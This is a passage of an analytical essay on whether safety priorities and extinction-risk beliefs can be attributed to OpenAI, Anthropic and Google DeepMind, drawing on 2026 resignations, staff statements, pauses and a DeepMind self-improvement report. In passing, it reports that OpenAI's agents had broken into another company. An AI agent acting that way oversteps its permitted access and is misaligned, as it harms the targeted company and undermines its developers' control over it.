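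Both accounts can be true if people at OpenAI, like the members of the seven-member committee, share the same values but disagree about the odds of an accident. Suppose they all think a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 5 per cent. Decision-makers who put the chance at 8 per cent for one model and 2 per cent for the next will hold back the first and release the second. A colleague whose estimates are three times as high would hold back both. The decision-makers can then truthfully say that they gave up a launch for safety, even though the colleague thinks they should also have given up the other.

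Robinson's diagnosis fits this reading fairly well. He blamed a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", which is a complaint about how OpenAI estimates risk. He could make that complaint without believing that his colleagues cared less than he did about an accident. He and Jain worked in the same part of the company, so even the safety team did not have a single view.

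Resignations complicate any count of opinion within a company because they change who is left to count. If 30 of 100 employees are seriously worried and 10 of them leave, the worried share of those who remain falls from 30 per cent to 22. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's previous safety chief, had already left before Robinson did, and the company had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. An analyst who does not know what those four thought about the risks should not assume they agreed with Robinson.

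### Why one employee's estimate is not Anthropic's

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for a company that puts safety first. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more careful of the two companies. It is a public benefit corporation, and its governance documents let a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, choose a majority of its directors. These arrangements affect who makes decisions if profit and the public interest conflict, but they do not require directors to hold any particular view of how dangerous AI is.

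Anthropic's policies have been less stable than its structure. It dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, according to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By early September it was promising to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident.

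Anthropic's priorities may have stayed the same, though an observer might conclude that they had changed twice in a year. As with the committee's successive chiefs, the company may instead have changed its estimate of how dangerous the next model was, or of how likely rivals were to slow down too.

A sharp public disagreement came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left two months before he would have received his shares in the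 company (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, treat as his personal estimate. However, The State of AI quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A casual reader could easily take "we" to mean the company.

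There are good reasons not to attribute Hubinger's estimate to Anthropic. No body with the authority to speak for Anthropic adopted it, so on French's account it is not a corporate belief, and Gilbert would find no joint commitment to it. The case is less clear on Lackey's account. Hubinger is plainly an operative member when Anthropic decides how to study alignment, but a significant share of the people with authority over training and releases would also have to hold a similar estimate, on compatible grounds. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, according to The Peak. His statement shows agreement only that extinction is possible, since someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could make it as readily as someone who puts it at 50.

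A prospectus could establish that Anthropic officially recognises a risk of extinction without revealing whether its directors think the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) points out that each would have to publish a prospectus disclosing its risks, perhaps including existential ones. Officers and directors sign this document, which gives it an authority that Hubinger's post lacks. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they rarely attach probabilities.

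Even if every director shared Hubinger's figure, an observer could not infer from it what Anthropic wants, because the estimate covers AI in general, whoever builds it. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if the company keeps going and 11 per cent if it withdraws, because less careful rivals would then lead the field. If they put safety above everything else, they would keep going. A critic might agree about the 10 per cent but think the chance would fall to 9 per cent if Anthropic withdrew, because the race would slow down. That critic would call the same conduct reckless. The two sides disagree about the decision because their estimates of the risk if Anthropic withdraws differ by two percentage points, and hardly anyone states that estimate in public.

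As far as outsiders can infer, the prevailing view at Anthropic is that the company should stay at the frontier and slow down in some circumstances. Hubinger's decision to stay is compatible with thinking that the company's participation reduces the danger. Coxon left and urged other researchers to consider leaving too.

### How widely the staff share these fears

A modal analyst would want a survey of what each company's employees believe about the risk, but no AI developer seems to have published one. The available evidence consists of letters, interviews and resignations, each of which measures something slightly different.

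Resignations over several years show that strong worry about AI risk exists at more than one company. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". But employees who are content do not attract public attention by staying, so resignations cannot show how common the worry is.

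The size of a post's audience does not show how worried AI developers' employees are. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, while Coxon's, which Fortune (2026) describes as nearly identical, passed 100 million within days. The public had become much more interested in the subject over those two years, but employees' concern need not have grown to the same extent.

Open letters have a similar weakness. The letter against OpenAI's restructuring came from outside experts and former employees, and the former employees may have left because they disagreed. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported another letter, from the summer of 2026, that called for controls on the pace of AI development. Such letters show how many people signed, but not how many read them and refused, or agreed but kept quiet for fear of their employer. The OpenAI letter of 2023 is the exception,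 because the total number of employees is known, but it was about Altman rather than risk.

Specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, would begin in 3 to 12 months. People who share this forecast may still disagree completely about whether self-improvement will be dangerous, and the specialists Gladstone interviewed were not necessarily typical of their colleagues.

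An analyst can say that some senior technical staff at Anthropic are seriously concerned about extinction, and that some people who knew OpenAI's safety work well thought it inadequate. Any claim about what most people at either company believe would be a guess.

### Self-improvement at Google DeepMind

The disagreement at Google DeepMind was about whether AI is already speeding up AI research. If it is, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In its October 2026 safety and security report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, the company concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole, and it rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now.

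That same week Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who works on Gemini, said that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create their successors. The article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) contrasts his claim with the report. In an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

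The report's conclusion rested partly on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. According to the report, AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or correct about 88 per cent of changes. The share of changes handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. An internal index built from 92 tests had improved by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before.

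The last pair of numbers is the most useful for deciding whether the statements conflict. An increase from 0.091 to 0.118 is about 30 per cent, which would be a major change if it were real. But DeepMind reported that the difference was not statistically significant, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. "No significant speed-up" is therefore consistent with either no speed-up or a substantial one that the index could not yet detect.

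AI could write most of the code without transforming the pace of research. Suppose coding takes up 30 per cent of researchers' time and AI makes it three times as fast. The total time for the same work falls from 100 units to 80, so research goes 25 per cent faster. A researcher who describes AI as a major factor in their work and a colleague who looks at the index and reports that nothing significant has happened may therefore both be sincere.

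The statements differ on one point. Argon scored above the long-term trend, and DeepMind credited this to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. If Kavukcuoglu was referring to Argon, he was giving a different explanation for the same gain. If he meant the models and releases that followed, the two claims can both be true. This second reading is possible for Kavukcuoglu because the report's figures stop in September, but not for Brin, who spoke in the week the report appeared.

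The purpose of each statement probably also matters. A safety report has to justify releasing the model, so its writers have a reason to find that acceleration is modest. An executive giving an interview has a reason to make progress sound rapid. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complained that the report's comparisons with older models were selected so that Argon always came out ahead, but he did not accuse the company of inventing results.

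Accounts of organisational goals differ on which belief to attribute to DeepMind. If the 12 people surveyed count as the organisation, the most common view was apparently that the speed-up was not significant. Under the prevailing view, Kavukcuoglu's belief should carry more weight because he can direct the lab's people and computing power. A decision-rule analyst would focus on the rule that a person checks every code change before release, whatever Brin or Kavukcuoglu believes about acceleration. That rule would matter more than either man's opinion unless the lab relaxed it to go faster.

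DeepMind's leadership also changed that year. Sky News Arabia's *ينفذ مهام معقدة ومتعددة الخطوات.. الكشف عن "جيميناي 4 آرغون"* reports that Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned, several leaders of the Gemini project left, and Google reorganised the lab. In September Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, and in October it launched Argon to try to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the lab's decision-makers had changed, but it kept trying to release a model that could compete.

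### Competitive models and safety first

Krasner's persistence check is hard for a young company to pass, but one narrow aim, building more capable models, comes close at all three developers. OpenAI kept pursuing it through the removal of its chief executive, a change of legal form, a lawsuit that might have broken it up and several pauses. DeepMind did so through the loss of its founder, and Anthropic did so while some of its own researchers warned of extinction. The aim also predicts what happened after each setback. OpenAI restarted its large training run once the new safeguards were in place, and followed a shelved model with another within two months.

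People inside these companies can support that aim for different reasons. One may want profit, another may want to keep less careful developers from taking the lead, and a third may want new medicines. A company can pursue the aim consistently even if its members disagree about the risk, so an outsider can attribute the aim to it with some confidence. This doesn't mean the company would pursue the aim regardless of the consequences, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 showed.

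"Putting safety first" is much harder to attribute, partly because it is so vague. Taken literally, it means accepting any delay for any reduction in risk, and a company that did so would never release anything. A more reasonable reading is that the company will accept large losses to avoid a catastrophe. The losses so far have been fairly small. OpenAI's training pause in the summer lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's delay lasted six. If a developer gives up two weeks of progress for a safeguard, an observer learns that it valued the safeguard at two weeks of progress or more, but not whether it would have given up a year.

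OpenAI's statements about the future are stronger than its record. Its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that if some safety standards cannot be met without slowing the growth of capabilities, "we should prioritize the former". He was writing about standards that governments should set. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes proposals in which Altman and Brockman called for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that companies taking more precautions would not fall behind the others. They added that OpenAI's pauses had already hurt it competitively, and that it had chosen to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

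OpenAI slowed down in August while Anthropic was insisting that it had no need to, and this counts in OpenAI's favour. A company determined to win regardless of the consequences would have been less likely to do this, so the pause is better evidence of OpenAI's goals than a promise to slow down if everyone else does. But it is limited evidence, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and a second break-in might have brought lawsuits, regulation and a failed share sale. Fear of those consequences would have led to the same two-week pause as fear of a wider catastrophe.

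A narrower safety aim fits the evidence better. Several times in 2026, OpenAI held back training or a release when its own tests or security failures revealed a problem, and went ahead when its own staff judged the problem fixed. An outsider can use that pattern to predict what OpenAI will do when the next model fails a test, but not when a model passes every test and a third of the staff think the tests are inadequate. Robinson's resignation suggests that such disagreements have already begun.

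The broad aim would be easier to attribute to a developer that gave up something it could not soon recover. For example, it might stay out of a profitable market for a year while a rival entered, or give an outside inspector a veto over its most advanced model. Its leaders would also have to record their estimate of the danger beforehand, as the committee's chiefs would.
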